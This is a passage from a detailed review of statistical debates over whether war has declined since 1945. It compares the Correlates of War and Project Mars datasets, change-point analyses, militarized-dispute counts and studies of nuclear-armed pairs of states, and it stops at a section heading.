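Clauset's figure avoids a real mistake. Searching a long record for its quietest stretch and then calculating how likely that stretch was will nearly always give a very low probability. But people who credit nuclear weapons with the Long Peace have a reason to look at the years after 1945 that does not depend on how quiet they were. Gaddis named the Long Peace after watching four decades of it, though, so the choice of period was not fully independent of the data. The fair figure probably lies between 5 and 62 per cent.

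The simulations also kept COW's starting years, and COW lists few wars in the first half of the nineteenth century, so a simulated history can easily have a quiet stretch in those decades. If COW is missing wars from that period, the 62 per cent figure is too high.

### The same question in Project Mars

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel used a simpler test on a longer list in *After the Hemoclysm*. Project Mars lists 203 wars that began from 1800 to 1950, or about 1.34 a year. At that rate, the 61 years from 1951 to 2011 would be expected to have about 82 wars, but the list has 49. If wars follow a Poisson process with an average of 82, the chance of 49 or fewer is below one in 10,000. The rate of 1.34 is an estimate from a limited number of wars, but the chance is still below one in a thousand after allowing for this.

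The result depends heavily on the base period. Wars on this list began about 1.5 times a year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 times a year from 1900 to 1950, and 0.80 times a year after that. A large part of the fall therefore came before nuclear weapons existed, as with Levy's great-power wars. If the rate for 1900 to 1950 had continued, about 63 wars would have begun after 1950. Spagat and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07 for the comparison between this number and the actual one. That p-value seems to count differences in either direction, and counting only shortfalls, as in their main test, gives about 0.04.

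They also ran a Bayesian version, in which they started from a belief about the rate of war and updated it with the wars after 1950. The probability that the later rate was lower is 91 per cent if the starting belief is based on data from 1800 to 1950, and 79 per cent if it is based on data from 1900 to 1950.

The evidence for a slowdown weakens as the minimum number of deaths rises. Spagat and colleagues repeated their main test for every possible minimum, using low and high estimates of deaths. With the low estimates, the slowdown is significant at the 2.5 per cent level for minimums up to about 4,000 deaths and at the 10 per cent level up to about 8,000. In their counts, ten wars with more than 100,000 dead began from 1800 to 1950. At that rate, about four would be expected in the next 61 years, and four occurred.

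| Wars counted in Project Mars | Base period | Expected, 1951–2011 | Observed | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1800–1950 | 82 | 49 | Below 0.01% |
| All | 1900–1950 | 63 | 49 | 4% |
| Above the median size (4,178 deaths) | 1800–1950 | 40 | 28 | 3% |
| More than 100,000 deaths | 1800–1950 | 4 | 4 | 62% |

By coincidence, the last row gives the same 62 per cent as Clauset's test. Project Mars also shows no slowdown when only the very largest wars are counted.

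That is weak evidence that nothing changed, because tests on so few wars have little statistical power. Spagat and colleagues calculated how often their method would detect a real slowdown. Wars above the median size began at about 0.59 a year over the whole period, a rate that would give 36 in the 61 years of the later period. A drop would be significant at the 2.5 per cent level only if that period had 24 or fewer. A true slowdown of 30 per cent would leave about 25 on average, so the test would miss it more often than not. It would usually detect a slowdown of 40 or 50 per cent, but would probably miss one of 10 or 20 per cent even among wars of all sizes.

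Clauset's large wars are rarer still. There were 24 in 181 years, and at that rate about 8.5 should begin in 64 years. Only a count of two or fewer would be significant at the same level. If the true rate had halved after 1939, the chance of a count that low would be about one in five. Clauset accepts that his test needs another century partly because there are so few large wars. He also concludes that any change since the Second World War cannot have been dramatic. That goes too far, because a halving would be dramatic and a test of this kind would usually miss it.

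### Where the two lists part

Most of the extra wars in Project Mars fall in the nineteenth century, when COW's test for a state depended on British and French diplomatic missions. Spagat and colleagues show the effect on COW's list, which for 1816 to 1913 has 16 wars among European states, 12 between a European state and another state, and 10 with no European state. The list has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa in those years, and none involving China before 1884, so it leaves out the Opium Wars.

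Project Mars does not require diplomatic recognition. A belligerent needs a capital, a population it can tax and an army that fights along front lines. This adds many colonial wars, as well as civil wars fought by conventional armies, such as the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. Clauset left civil wars out, arguing that they have different causes and tend to be smaller, so adding them would make the result harder to interpret.

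The starting dates add to the difference. Project Mars begins in 1800 and so includes the Napoleonic Wars. COW begins in 1816, but its first interstate war is the French invasion of Spain in 1823. Spagat and colleagues name nine conflicts between 1816 and 1823 that COW's interstate list leaves out, among them the Greek War of Independence and the Third Maratha War in India. However, a list that starts during the Napoleonic Wars may overstate how violent the early nineteenth century normally was.

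Project Mars has a lower death threshold, so it also includes smaller wars, and the decline in frequency is clearest among these. Missing records are unlikely to explain this decline because reporting has improved since the 1820s.

Spagat and colleagues call COW's list Eurocentric. They are right for a history of warfare, but the added colonial conquests are a doubtful comparison for a test of nuclear deterrence. Such conquests became rare partly because few unconquered territories remained and later because the empires broke up. Spagat and colleagues list the end of decolonization among the reasons for the decline. None of their tests separates colonial wars from the rest, so the 33 missing wars after 1950 may have little to do with caution between armed states.

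### Fewer wars or smaller wars

The lists also disagree about how war changed. On COW's list, interstate wars became more frequent but smaller. It has 56 that began from 1823 to 1939, or 0.48 a year, and 39 that began from 1940 to 2003, or 0.61 a year. Nineteen of the earlier wars were large by Clauset's definition, compared with five of the later ones. In a 2018 article for the University of Oslo, the statistician Nils Lid Hjort put the median at 11,808 battle deaths for wars that began before 1945 and 5,330 for wars that began after it.

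Project Mars shows the reverse. Wars became less frequent, but the typical war became slightly larger, and 28 of the 49 wars after 1950 were larger than the list's median war. Both lists can therefore support the claim that war has declined, but for opposite reasons.

The distinction matters for claims about technology because a weapon could affect how often wars start, how far they grow, or both. Clauset, Walter and colleagues studied growth separately, using annual death estimates for conflicts from 1946 to 2008. They found that a war's deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold, and that wars became very large mainly through such jumps. A war's duration was only weakly related to its size. Very large civil wars tended to become less deadly, whereas interstate wars kept the same risk of growing.

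If nuclear weapons work by making governments stop before a war grows, the number of wars could stay level or rise while the largest ones disappear. COW's record since 1940 fits this pattern. A fall in the number of small wars, as in Project Mars, would need another explanation, because most states that fight small wars have no nuclear weapons.

### Searching for the year of change

Some of the strongest claims that nothing changed come from tests that do not compare two periods. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) assembled 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 military and civilian casualties combined. They found that large wars over the past 500 years occurred at random, with no trend. They also estimated that the true average size of a war is at least one and a half times the average in their data, because the worst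 possible wars have not happened yet. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of prediction methods, concludes from this work that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, replied that a test of a whole record can miss a late change. They imagined a coin that lands heads half the time for 500 flips and 30 per cent of the time for the next 65. All 565 flips would produce about 270 heads, only 13 fewer than expected from a fair coin, so nobody would suspect a change. They also objected that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to let other researchers examine their data.

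Project Mars is a real example of the same problem. Spagat and colleagues tested whether its wars from 1800 to 2011 fit a single Poisson process and got a p-value of 0.39, which gives no reason to suspect a change in the rate of war. Yet that rate was 40 per cent lower after 1950 than before.

To find a break in the series, a change-point study splits it at each possible date, fits a separate distribution to the wars on either side, and picks the date at which the two distributions fit the data best. Hjort did this for the 51 wars to which Clauset had fitted a power law and found the clearest break in February 1965, the month in which the interstate phase of the Vietnam War begins in COW. The exponent α was 1.45 before that date and 1.93 afterwards. A war that had already passed 7,061 deaths therefore had about a 35 per cent chance of growing to ten times that size before 1965 and about a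 12 per cent chance afterwards.

Hjort's p-value for this difference was 0.007, but the calculation treats 1965 as if he had chosen it before looking at the data. He also ran two checks that did not fix the date in advance. One was not significant, and the other, which he had tuned to detect this kind of break, had a p-value of 0.06.

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, then modelled all 95 wars instead of only the larger ones, and the most likely date for the break moved to 1950. The uncertainty is wide, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), which revisits their result, also gives 1939 and 1965 as likely dates. Håvard Nygård told Science Norway that wars after Korea killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Hjort told the university's magazine, Apollon, that the break could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the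 Vietnam War, though he saw a clear difference between the earlier and later wars whatever the date. The date matters for a claim about nuclear weapons, because 1939 was before the bomb existed and 1965 was twenty years after its first use.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several breaks and made no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Adding breaks always improves the fit, so such methods penalize each one. Fagan and colleagues used two different penalties and trusted a break most when both produced it. On COW's wars of all types combined, they found breaks in 1913 and 1946. On a broader list compiled by Kristian Gleditsch, they found several candidates, including 1936, 1946 and 1994.

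They interpret the breaks around 1910 and 1950 as the start and end of an unusually violent period. This reading supports the claim that wars became less deadly after 1950, but only compared with the decades just before. The same pattern would appear if the world had returned to nineteenth-century conditions.

### Dividing by world population

Several of these results depend on whether researchers measure a war's size by its deaths or by its deaths divided by world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, applied one method to both measures, using 570 interstate and civil wars from Gleditsch's list. For each year from 1859 to 1970, he estimated the probability that wars above a given size made up a smaller share of all wars after that year than before it, then averaged the probabilities over a range of sizes. The average never rose above 0.37 for raw deaths,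 but for deaths divided by world population it passed 0.66, the level he took as "likely", and the strongest candidate for the start of the decline was 1947.

The raw figure is slightly too low because one of his nine cut-offs is 1,000 deaths. Every war on the list meets that cut-off, so the estimated probability of decline there is always zero. Leaving it out would raise the peak to about 0.42, which still favours no decline.

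Population makes so much difference because it grew so fast. Hjort puts the world's population at about 1 billion in 1800 and 6.9 billion in 2010. A war that killed 100,000 soldiers would have killed about 10 of every 100,000 people in 1800 but only 1.4 in 2010. To be as severe relative to population, the later war would have had to kill about seven times as many soldiers.

Spagat and van Weezel retested Clauset's no-change hypothesis after dividing deaths by population, using Gleditsch's list of wars, moving the break from 1945 to 1950, and adding civil wars. With all four changes, they could reject the hypothesis for a wide range of war sizes. They then examined each change separately and found that dividing by population was essential. The later break mattered because it put the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War in the earlier period. Adding civil wars also mattered,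 probably because it supplied more cases.

Spagat and van Weezel tested what share of wars grew large, and choosing Gleditsch's list of 136 interstate wars over COW's list of 95 made no real difference to their result. At that time, they broadly accepted that the rate of new wars had not fallen. Their result does not contradict the one from Project Mars, because omitting nineteenth-century wars can change the number of wars a great deal without changing the share that grew large.

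Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes each person adds equally to the violence, wherever they live. By that reasoning, he writes, doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. Population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if wars stay the same. He makes the same objection to dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states. Cirillo and Taleb add a moral objection from the psychologist Robert Epstein, who asked why anyone should be satisfied with a merely relative decrease.

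Spagat and colleagues reply with a comparison to homicide. In 2018, India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador, but its homicide rate was less than a sixteenth of El Salvador's. Both facts are useful, but someone deciding where it is safer to live needs the rate. Similarly, war deaths per 100,000 people measure the risk that war posed to an average person. Lacina, Gleditsch and Russett used this measure and found that it fell after the Second World War. Clauset accepts that such figures can be useful.

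Dividing by population correctly measures personal risk, but it is a poor way to find out whether a weapon made governments more cautious, because population growth alone would lower the risk per person. Richardson took a middle course. He assumed that a larger population would produce more wars, but less than in proportion, and calculated that the number should grow with population raised to the power of 0.57. On Hjort's figures, population rose about 2.6-fold from 1800 to 1950, so the number of wars should have risen by about 70 per cent. Richardson instead found a slight decrease between 1820 and 1949, which he cautiously took as a hint that people had become less warlike.

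The Project Mars results depend on which measure is used. With raw deaths, the evidence of a slowdown fades for wars with more than a few thousand dead. With deaths per 100,000 people, it remains significant at the 2.5 per cent level up to 2.7 deaths per 100,000, or about 200,000 deaths today. Some of the difference may come from dividing by population, which Fagan and colleagues showed in simulations can create a break or erase a real one. They suspect that a sudden change in population growth caused one break they found in the 1950s.

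### Ukraine and the end of the lists

The lists of wars in these tests all end before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. To account for this, Spagat and colleagues calculated how many new wars between 2012 and 2031 would overturn their results. Four wars in the top quarter by size would push the p-value above 0.05. Five wars of that size began between 1992 and 2011, all before 1998. By March 2023, Spagat and colleagues judged that the war in Ukraine had almost certainly become one of the four. Ethiopia's war in Tigray, which began in 2020 and involved front lines and very heavy losses, is probably another.

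The result for wars of all sizes is much more robust. At the rate of 1800 to 1950, about 109 wars would be expected to begin between 1951 and 2031. For the shortfall to become statistically insignificant, about 43 would have to begin in the last twenty of those years. That is more than two a year, a higher rate than in the nineteenth century.

Adding the war in Ukraine also changes little in Clauset's test. About 2.5 large wars would be expected to begin from 2004 to 2022 at the rate for the whole record, and about 1.5 at the slower rate since 1940. If Ukraine was the only one, the count is consistent with either rate. Ukraine would then be the sixth large interstate war in 83 years, or about one every 14 years.

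Research published since the invasion of Ukraine has mostly kept using the older data. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, mention Ukraine as a reason to study interstate war, but their data end in 2014. They measured how long each pair of states went from the end of one conflict to the start of the next, and found that these gaps also follow a power law. This means very long gaps are more common than they would be if each pair had a constant risk of fighting, so a long peace between two rivals is weaker evidence that their relationship has changed.

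## Militarized disputes and the claim that wars are becoming more frequent

Because wars are rare, some researchers count militarized interstate disputes (MIDs) instead. COW lists more than 2,000 of these threats, displays and uses of force since 1816, and a dispute can qualify without any deaths. The economists Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf used MIDs to argue that conflict between states has grown more frequent for over a century.

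### A rise of two per cent a year

Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, counted the pairs of states in conflict each year from 1870 to 2001, including every dispute at hostility level 3 (a display of force) or above. The number of pairs grew by about 2 per cent a year. It averaged 7.6 from 1871 to 1913, 18.8 from 1914 to 1945, 37.3 from 1946 to 1990 and 45.2 from 1991 to 2001. The world wars disturbed the trend, but after 1945 the series returned to its pre-1914 path.

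No single country accounts for the rise. The United States took part in about a tenth of the conflicts, and the trend remains when it is removed. Harrison and Wolf also argued against the possible explanation that more countries now join coalitions in distant wars for show, citing an earlier finding that the average distance between countries at war fell from more than 5,000 kilometres in the 1950s to less than 2,500 in the 1990s.

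"The Frequency of Wars" (Harrison and Wolf, 2012) attributes much of the rise in militarized disputes since 1870 to the growing number of states. The world had fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by 2000, so the number of pairs of states that could fight each other grew from about 1,000 to over 17,000.

### Cheaper weapons and more states able to fight

Trade and democracy also spread over this period, and many theorists expected both to make governments less willing to fight. Harrison and Wolf therefore looked at governments' ability to fight, and argued that wars became more frequent because governments were more able to wage them.

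The technology argument is that destructive power has been getting cheaper relative to other goods for centuries. A modern warship costs far more than a sailing ship, but the destructive power of warships has grown faster than their price. After 1945, one aircraft with one atomic bomb could do the damage that had taken fleets of bombers several years. Governments also became better at raising money for war. No sixteenth-century ruler could raise more than about 5 per cent of national income in central revenue, while Nazi Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union raised 60 to 70 per cent in the Second World War. Long-distance trade also let a state fight a neighbour and still buy food from the other side of the world. Each new state gained the right to choose between war and peace.

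Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, objected that weapons became cheaper for everyone. If the price of arms halves for two rivals, neither has a better chance of winning. They also argued that more destructive weapons give both sides a stronger reason to settle. Harrison and Wolf (2012), in a reply also titled *The Frequency of Wars*, said that they had not claimed a simple link between the price of arms and the risk of war. In their view, the risk depends on the cost of war relative to the cost of trade. They added that greater destructive power can make striking first more tempting and threats of retaliation less credible.

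Neither side tested the technology argument. Harrison and Wolf's regressions include trade, democracy and the number of states, but no measure of what weapons cost. They made the technology argument as narrative because they thought the available statistics were too crude. The smooth trend does not help them much, since it does not bend upward in 1945, when by their own account destruction became drastically cheaper. It does not bend downward either, as believers in nuclear deterrence would expect, but few states had nuclear weapons, and their caution would barely change a worldwide count of pairs of states in dispute.

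### Salmon boats, the Spratly Islands and Czechoslovakia

Gleditsch and Pickering objected mainly that most of the disputes in Harrison and Wolf's data are not wars. The data contain 107 wars, 1,553 uses of force and 569 displays of force, so about one in twenty disputes was a war. Only 313 of the 1,553 uses of force, about 20 per cent, had any recorded deaths.

One of the uses of force was Canada's seizure of four American fishing boats in the Pacific Northwest in May 1997, after talks on salmon quotas broke down. Canada released the boats within three days, once their captains had appeared in court and paid a fine. COW treats every seizure of a foreign vessel by a coastguard as a use of force. Gleditsch and Pickering cite estimates that fishing disputes make up about 7 per cent of all MIDs from 1945 to 2001 and about a quarter of those between democracies.

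The Spratly Islands, a contested archipelago in the South China Sea with about five square kilometres of land, account for 12 disputes. In one of them, the Philippines ordered more patrols after sighting unspecified Chinese and Vietnamese vessels. The First and Second World Wars each count as one dispute. COW's coders start a new dispute when more than six months pass between incidents, but they do not open new ones between two states while they are at war. A long, low-level quarrel can therefore add more disputes to the dataset than a world war does.

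Harrison and Wolf replied that they had counted pairs of states, which gives large wars more weight. By their reckoning, the Second World War contains up to 155 pairs. Seven Axis countries faced 18 opponents, which makes 126 pairs, and changes of side by France, Italy, Bulgaria and Romania add 29. Counting pairs answers the complaint about the Spratlys, but many of those pairs never fought each other. Finland, for example, was on the opposite side from Britain and the United States, but neither country took military action against Finnish forces.

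Harrison and Wolf also argued that a dispute without deaths need not be trivial. The German occupation of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states both appear in the data as uses of force with no recorded deaths and no military response, but most historians would call them acts of war. Harrison and Wolf then searched the descriptions of the 164 uses of force between 1992 and 2001. "Fish" or "boat" appeared in 30 per cent of them, and words such as "troop", "attack", "bomb" or "kill" appeared in two thirds.

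The salmon dispute and the occupation of Czechoslovakia thus share the same hostility level, and a count of deaths does not distinguish them. Harrison and Wolf accepted that "conflict" or "dispute" would have been more precise than "war". Their finding holds for disputes, but it does not support their paper's opening sentence, that wars are becoming more frequent.

### How strong the evidence of decline is

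For wars themselves, Gleditsch and Pickering counted the interstate wars under way in each year up to 2010, using a list that covers many nineteenth-century states missing from COW. A straight line through the counts slopes slightly downward, but the slope is not statistically significant and the line explains only 2 per cent of the variation. A curve fits better. It rises until the second half of the nineteenth century, falls, rises to a smaller peak in the 1960s and then drops to its lowest level after the Cold War. The list has no interstate wars from 2004 to 2010.

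This is good evidence that interstate war became rarer after the 1960s and weak evidence of a decline since 1816. The count also includes ongoing wars, so it could fall just because wars became shorter. Reiter doubts that interstate war declined during the Cold War, because he and his colleagues found several wars that COW had missed, including fighting between China and Taiwan in the 1950s and a war between France and Tunisia in 1961. But he observed in 2020 that the world had gone 17 years without an interstate war, with the arguable exception of Russia's conflict with Ukraine.

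Both sides also had to explain why disputes rose while wars did not. Gleditsch and Pickering suspected that coders find minor incidents more easily in recent decades because news coverage is far better. Harrison and Wolf replied that better coverage should have increased the share of low-level disputes in the data, but threats and displays of force made up a larger share in the late nineteenth century than in the 1990s. This reply is only partly convincing, because boat seizures and border incidents count as uses of force, and nineteenth-century newspapers might have ignored them.

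### Dividing by the number of pairs

Harrison and Wolf agree with their critics that the chance of conflict between any pair of states has fallen. Until about 1950, the number of states changed little and the conflict rate per pair fluctuated but tended to rise. The rate then fell to the level of the 1870s or lower, but new states added pairs so quickly that the total number of conflicts kept growing. On their figures, the yearly number of conflicts rose about sixfold from 1871–1913 to 1991–2001, while the number of pairs has risen about seventeenfold since 1870. The rate per pair therefore fell by roughly two thirds.

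Gleditsch and Pickering think that a count of pairs of states at war makes sense only as a share of all pairs. Harrison and Wolf object that people share one planet, however many states it has, and that new states do not appear by accident. Many emerged from war, and their creation gave more governments the power to start wars.

They illustrated this with an example. From 1992 to 2001 the world had on average 187 countries, 92 of them non-democracies, and 38 pairs of countries a year were in conflict. All of the pairs in conflict included at least one non-democracy. The world had about 12,900 pairs with at least one non-democracy, so each had about a 0.3 per cent chance of conflict in a year. If one more non-democracy came into being, it would form a pair with each of the 187 existing countries, and its chance of avoiding conflict with all of them for a year would be 0.997^187, or 57 per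 cent. It would therefore have a 43 per cent chance of at least one conflict in a year and a 99.6 per cent chance over a decade. A new democracy would risk conflict only with the 92 non-democracies, so its chance would be 24 per cent in a year and 94 per cent over a decade.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every pair of states has the same risk, whether or not they are neighbours, and that the new state adds risk without removing any. When a country splits, its parts take over borders and quarrels that the old country had. The 43 per cent includes any conflict with a display of force or worse. If one conflict in twenty became a war, as in the data as a whole, the chance of a war would be about 3 per cent a year.

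The rate of disputes per pair of governments is a better guide than the total to whether a weapon made governments more or less cautious, since the total can rise just because there are more governments. However, most of the pairs included in that rate could never have fought.

### Braumoeller's rate per relevant pair

Braumoeller, who had found nothing remarkable about seventy years without a systemic war, tried to solve this by counting only the pairs of states that could realistically fight. According to the Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing?* (2013), the yearly number of uses of force held roughly steady until the First World War and then rose. When he divided that number by the number of relevant pairs, he found essentially no change in 200 years. He concluded that states were as willing to fight each other as before, but less able to because empires had broken up into countries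 that were smaller, weaker and farther apart.

This is almost the opposite of Harrison and Wolf's account, in which the ability to fight has spread. Both can be true only if more states now have armies but each can reach fewer opponents.

The result depends on what makes a pair relevant. Braumoeller's strictest definition, which he described to *Popular Science*, covers only neighbours, including those separated by up to 150 miles of sea. That leaves out most of the countries the United States has fought. The usual definition adds every pair that includes a major power. Braumoeller preferred a third approach, developed with Austin Carson, which uses distance and power to estimate how easily two states could fight and counts each pair as a fraction of an opportunity. In *Is War Disappearing?*, the political scientist Miles Williams applied these rules to 1816. COW's 23 states formed 253 pairs,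 of which 60 were neighbours and 124 were relevant by the usual definition, while the Braumoeller-Carson estimate was about 100 opportunities.

Williams then recalculated the rate up to 2014 from a newer set of events, dividing all new disputes by the usual number of relevant pairs and averaging over twenty-year periods. The rate was low in the decades after Napoleon, rose in the middle of the nineteenth century and peaked around the world wars. It was somewhat high during the Cold War and otherwise stayed a little below 0.75 per cent a year. Three other versions, which counted only uses of force, divided by Braumoeller's estimated opportunities, or did both, moved in much the same way from year to year, though Williams tested only the first for statistical significance.

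The usual definition of relevant pairs of states has a weakness in 1991, the year that matters most. COW restored Germany and Japan to its list of major powers that year, which made each of them relevant to every other state. This added some 300 pairs at once and would have lowered the rate of disputes per pair even if governments had behaved as before.

In his later work, Braumoeller no longer described the rate as flat throughout. He told Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours that it had risen gradually for most of two centuries, then dropped by more than half at the end of the Cold War. To date the changes, he used a change-point test, shuffling the data thousands of times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Some versions of the test also showed a rise around the 1850s or 1860s and a small fall after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

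| What was counted | Divided by | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in conflict, displays of force and above (Harrison and Wolf) | Nothing | 1870–2001 | Up about 2% a year |
| The same | All pairs | 1870–2001 | Tended to rise until about 1950, then fell to the level of the 1870s or below |
| Interstate wars under way (Gleditsch and Pickering) | Nothing | 1816–2010 | Peaks in the later nineteenth century and the 1960s, then a fall |
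| Uses of force that met a military response (Braumoeller) | Relevant pairs | Since 1816 | Gradual rise, then a fall of over half after the Cold War |
| All new disputes (Williams) | Relevant pairs | 1816–2014 | Peaks in the world wars, otherwise fairly stable since about 1850 |

Braumoeller attributed the changes to international orders, which are groups of states that accept common rules. States within an order fight each other less, but states in rival orders may fight more, as the Western and communist blocs did. He developed this idea after noticing that the breaks in his graph fell near the collapse of the Concert of Europe and the end of the Cold War, so those dates cannot be used to test it. Spagat thinks the explanation is compatible with Pinker's account. Nuclear weapons existed both before and after the rate fell, so they cannot explain the fall on their own.

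### Whether any use of force could start a war

Braumoeller's method assumes that a government that uses force is, in his words, "rolling the dice", because it cannot know how far the fighting will spread. The number of uses of force therefore measures how often governments are willing to risk war.

The salmon dispute is a counterexample, since nobody expected Canada and the United States to fight over four boats. Pinker raised a similar objection about attacks on countries too weak to respond, such as an American warship firing missiles from offshore. Braumoeller accepted the objection and afterward counted only uses of force that the other side answered with force.

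In Harrison and Wolf's data, 844 of the 1,553 uses of force below the level of war met with such a response. With the 107 wars included, about one in nine reciprocated cases became a war, compared with one in sixteen of all uses of force. Counting only reciprocated cases therefore helps, but it also excludes the occupation of Czechoslovakia, because the Czechoslovak army did not resist.

The premise requires only that the dangerous share of uses of force stay about the same over time, but there is evidence that it did not. Harrison and Wolf's own figures show that wars declined as a proportion of disputes over the twentieth century. Either governments became better at stopping clashes before they grew, or coders recorded more of the small ones. In the first case, the rate of war would have fallen even if the rate of uses of force held steady. In the second, the recorded rate of uses of force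 is too low for the early years, and the true rate has fallen.

Braumoeller's other tests do not settle this. He found that wars were as likely as ever to grow from 10,000 deaths to 100,000, but his list for that test contains only conflicts that had already passed 1,000 deaths, so it cannot show whether clashes became less likely to turn into wars. He saw no general downward trend in the rate at which wars began, though he put less faith in that result because there are so few wars. He added up COW's interstate, extra-state and non-state wars and found no change in their number over 200 years, but that count has no denominator because nobody has a list of all the colonies and armed groups that might have fought.

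The premise is especially risky for claims about technology, because a weapon that only kept clashes from growing into wars would have no effect on Braumoeller's measure.

### Errors in the dispute data

All these studies depend on COW's dispute records, which contain many mistakes. After a five-year review, Gibler, Miller and Little recommended dropping 251 disputes, more than a tenth of the total (*An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*). They could find no militarized incident for some of these, and others duplicated another entry. They also proposed major changes to 234 disputes, such as a different year or list of participants, and minor changes to 1,009. By a later version, Gibler and colleagues had changed something in over 72 per cent of the data.

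COW's data team replied in *Updating The Militarized Interstate Dispute Data* (2020) that it agreed with about 76 per cent of the proposed deletions and mergers, but doubted that the changes overturned as many published findings as the critics believed. Miller, Gibler and Little (2021), in *The Importance of Correct Measurement*, countered that the team had still not examined more than ten thousand changed values. The original review found that the errors made little difference to what predicts the start of a dispute, but that results on escalation, duration and reciprocation changed a great deal, and some reversed.

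Harrison and Wolf used reciprocation to show that most uses of force were serious, and Braumoeller used it as his filter. In *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (2023), Gibler and Miller describe an ambush in which the victims fight back and kill some of the attackers. If the coders know who attacked first, they record no reciprocation. If the ambush was so remote that nobody knows who started it, they record a clash, which counts as reciprocated by default. The same fight can therefore pass or fail Braumoeller's filter depending on how well someone documented it.

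Gibler and Miller's codebook describes the Militarized Interstate Confrontations, a list covering 1816 to 2014 that they built to replace COW's. They leave out cases with no surviving source, and they do not treat the closing of a border as a blockade. They also remove double counting around the world wars. COW lists Germany and Belgium in a dispute from November 1939 to May 1940 and also in the Second World War from August 1939, so it counts the same incidents twice. This double counting weakens Harrison and Wolf's defence that the Second World War is well represented because at least 30 related disputes accompany it.

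Other entries come from attacks on private citizens. If a state seizes a foreign fishing boat and the boat's government protests, COW records a dispute between the two states. Gibler and Little (2017), in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816–2001*, found that mixing such cases with clashes between armed forces biases most analyses of conflict. Gibler and Miller now keep them in a separate file.

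Some clusters are large enough to affect a trend. In *MID Data*, Gibler identified 84 disputes, almost 4 per cent of the total, as attacks on shipping during the Tanker War between Iran and Iraq from 1984 to 1988. If each involved one pair of states, they would add about 17 conflicts a year to a period in which Harrison and Wolf's yearly average was 37. Another 40 disputes each consist of a single declaration of war during one of the world wars.

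The corrections do not seem to undermine Braumoeller's basic finding, because Williams used Gibler and Miller's events and still found no long-run decline in the rate per relevant pair. But the corrections cannot add minor incidents that nobody recorded, so the doubt about early sources remains.

### Keeping only disputes with deaths

To exclude trivial disputes, many researchers keep only disputes in which at least one soldier died. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!*, from the same project as the new list, argues against this. The filter would drop the Berlin Blockade, the Sudetenland crisis of 1938 and the Cuban Missile Crisis, which could have led to nuclear war. Gibler and Miller's project has given names to more than 235 confrontations without deaths, a rough sign of how many were historically important.

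The Cuban case is less clear than the argument suggests. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. A coder who counted his death would keep the crisis in the data. The filter would then include the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War only because of one death, although the danger came from the nuclear missiles in Cuba and would have been much the same if Anderson had survived.

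The filter also keeps more than 270 confrontations that had between 1 and 25 deaths, most of which had no real risk of escalating into war. In 1931 a Greek soldier crossed the border to tell Bulgarian troops that some mules were wandering across it. The Bulgarians misunderstood and shot him dead. In 1965 a stray herd of sheep led to a clash between Turkish and Syrian forces that killed two Turks.

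COW gives no death toll for more than 280 disputes, over 10 per cent of the total, and most studies that use the filter discard them. Gleditsch and Pickering's figure of 20 per cent for fatal uses of force may therefore be too low, though it would reach only about 38 per cent even if every dispute with a missing figure had been a fatal use of force. Gibler and Miller's project traced the deaths in these disputes and found almost forty with at least 100 dead. Eleven of them had 1,000 or more, and COW already listed four of those as wars.

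## Whether pairs of nuclear-armed states fight fewer wars

Only a few pairs of states since 1945 have had nuclear weapons on both sides. If these pairs fight wars at a different rate from other pairs in the same years, the date alone cannot explain the difference, as it could in the argument from the Long Peace. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, made this comparison and found that the odds of war are much lower when both states have nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, repeated it with other methods and found no significant difference. Much of the disagreement arises because the data contain no war between two nuclear-armed states.

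### Pairs of states, year by year

These studies treat a pair of states in a single year, or pair-year, as one observation, so Britain and France in 1975 are one observation and Britain and France in 1976 are another. For each pair-year, Rauchhaus recorded whether neither state, one state or both had nuclear weapons, and whether the two came into conflict at several levels of violence, from low-level militarized disputes up to war. He included pairs from all over the world, which gave him hundreds of thousands of observations. A regression then estimates how much nuclear weapons change the odds of conflict, controlling for other influences such as the distance between the two states.

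He finds that militarized disputes and wars are both more likely when only one state has nuclear weapons. When both have them, the odds of war fall sharply, but the two states take more risks in smaller disputes.

Rauchhaus took this as support for the stability-instability paradox, which Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, trace to a 1965 essay by Glenn Snyder. The argument is that if each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, neither will start a nuclear war. That confidence makes conventional fighting less frightening, so small conflicts should become more common. In Charles Glaser's phrase, mutual assured destruction "makes the world safe for conventional war". Robert Jervis doubted this because a government that starts a small war cannot be sure it will stay small.

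The stability-instability paradox predicts that nuclear weapons lead to fewer conflicts above some level of violence and more below it. This makes the choice of threshold unusually important, because a researcher who counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths could find the opposite effect from one who counts those with at least 25.

### A reduction of 2.7 million times

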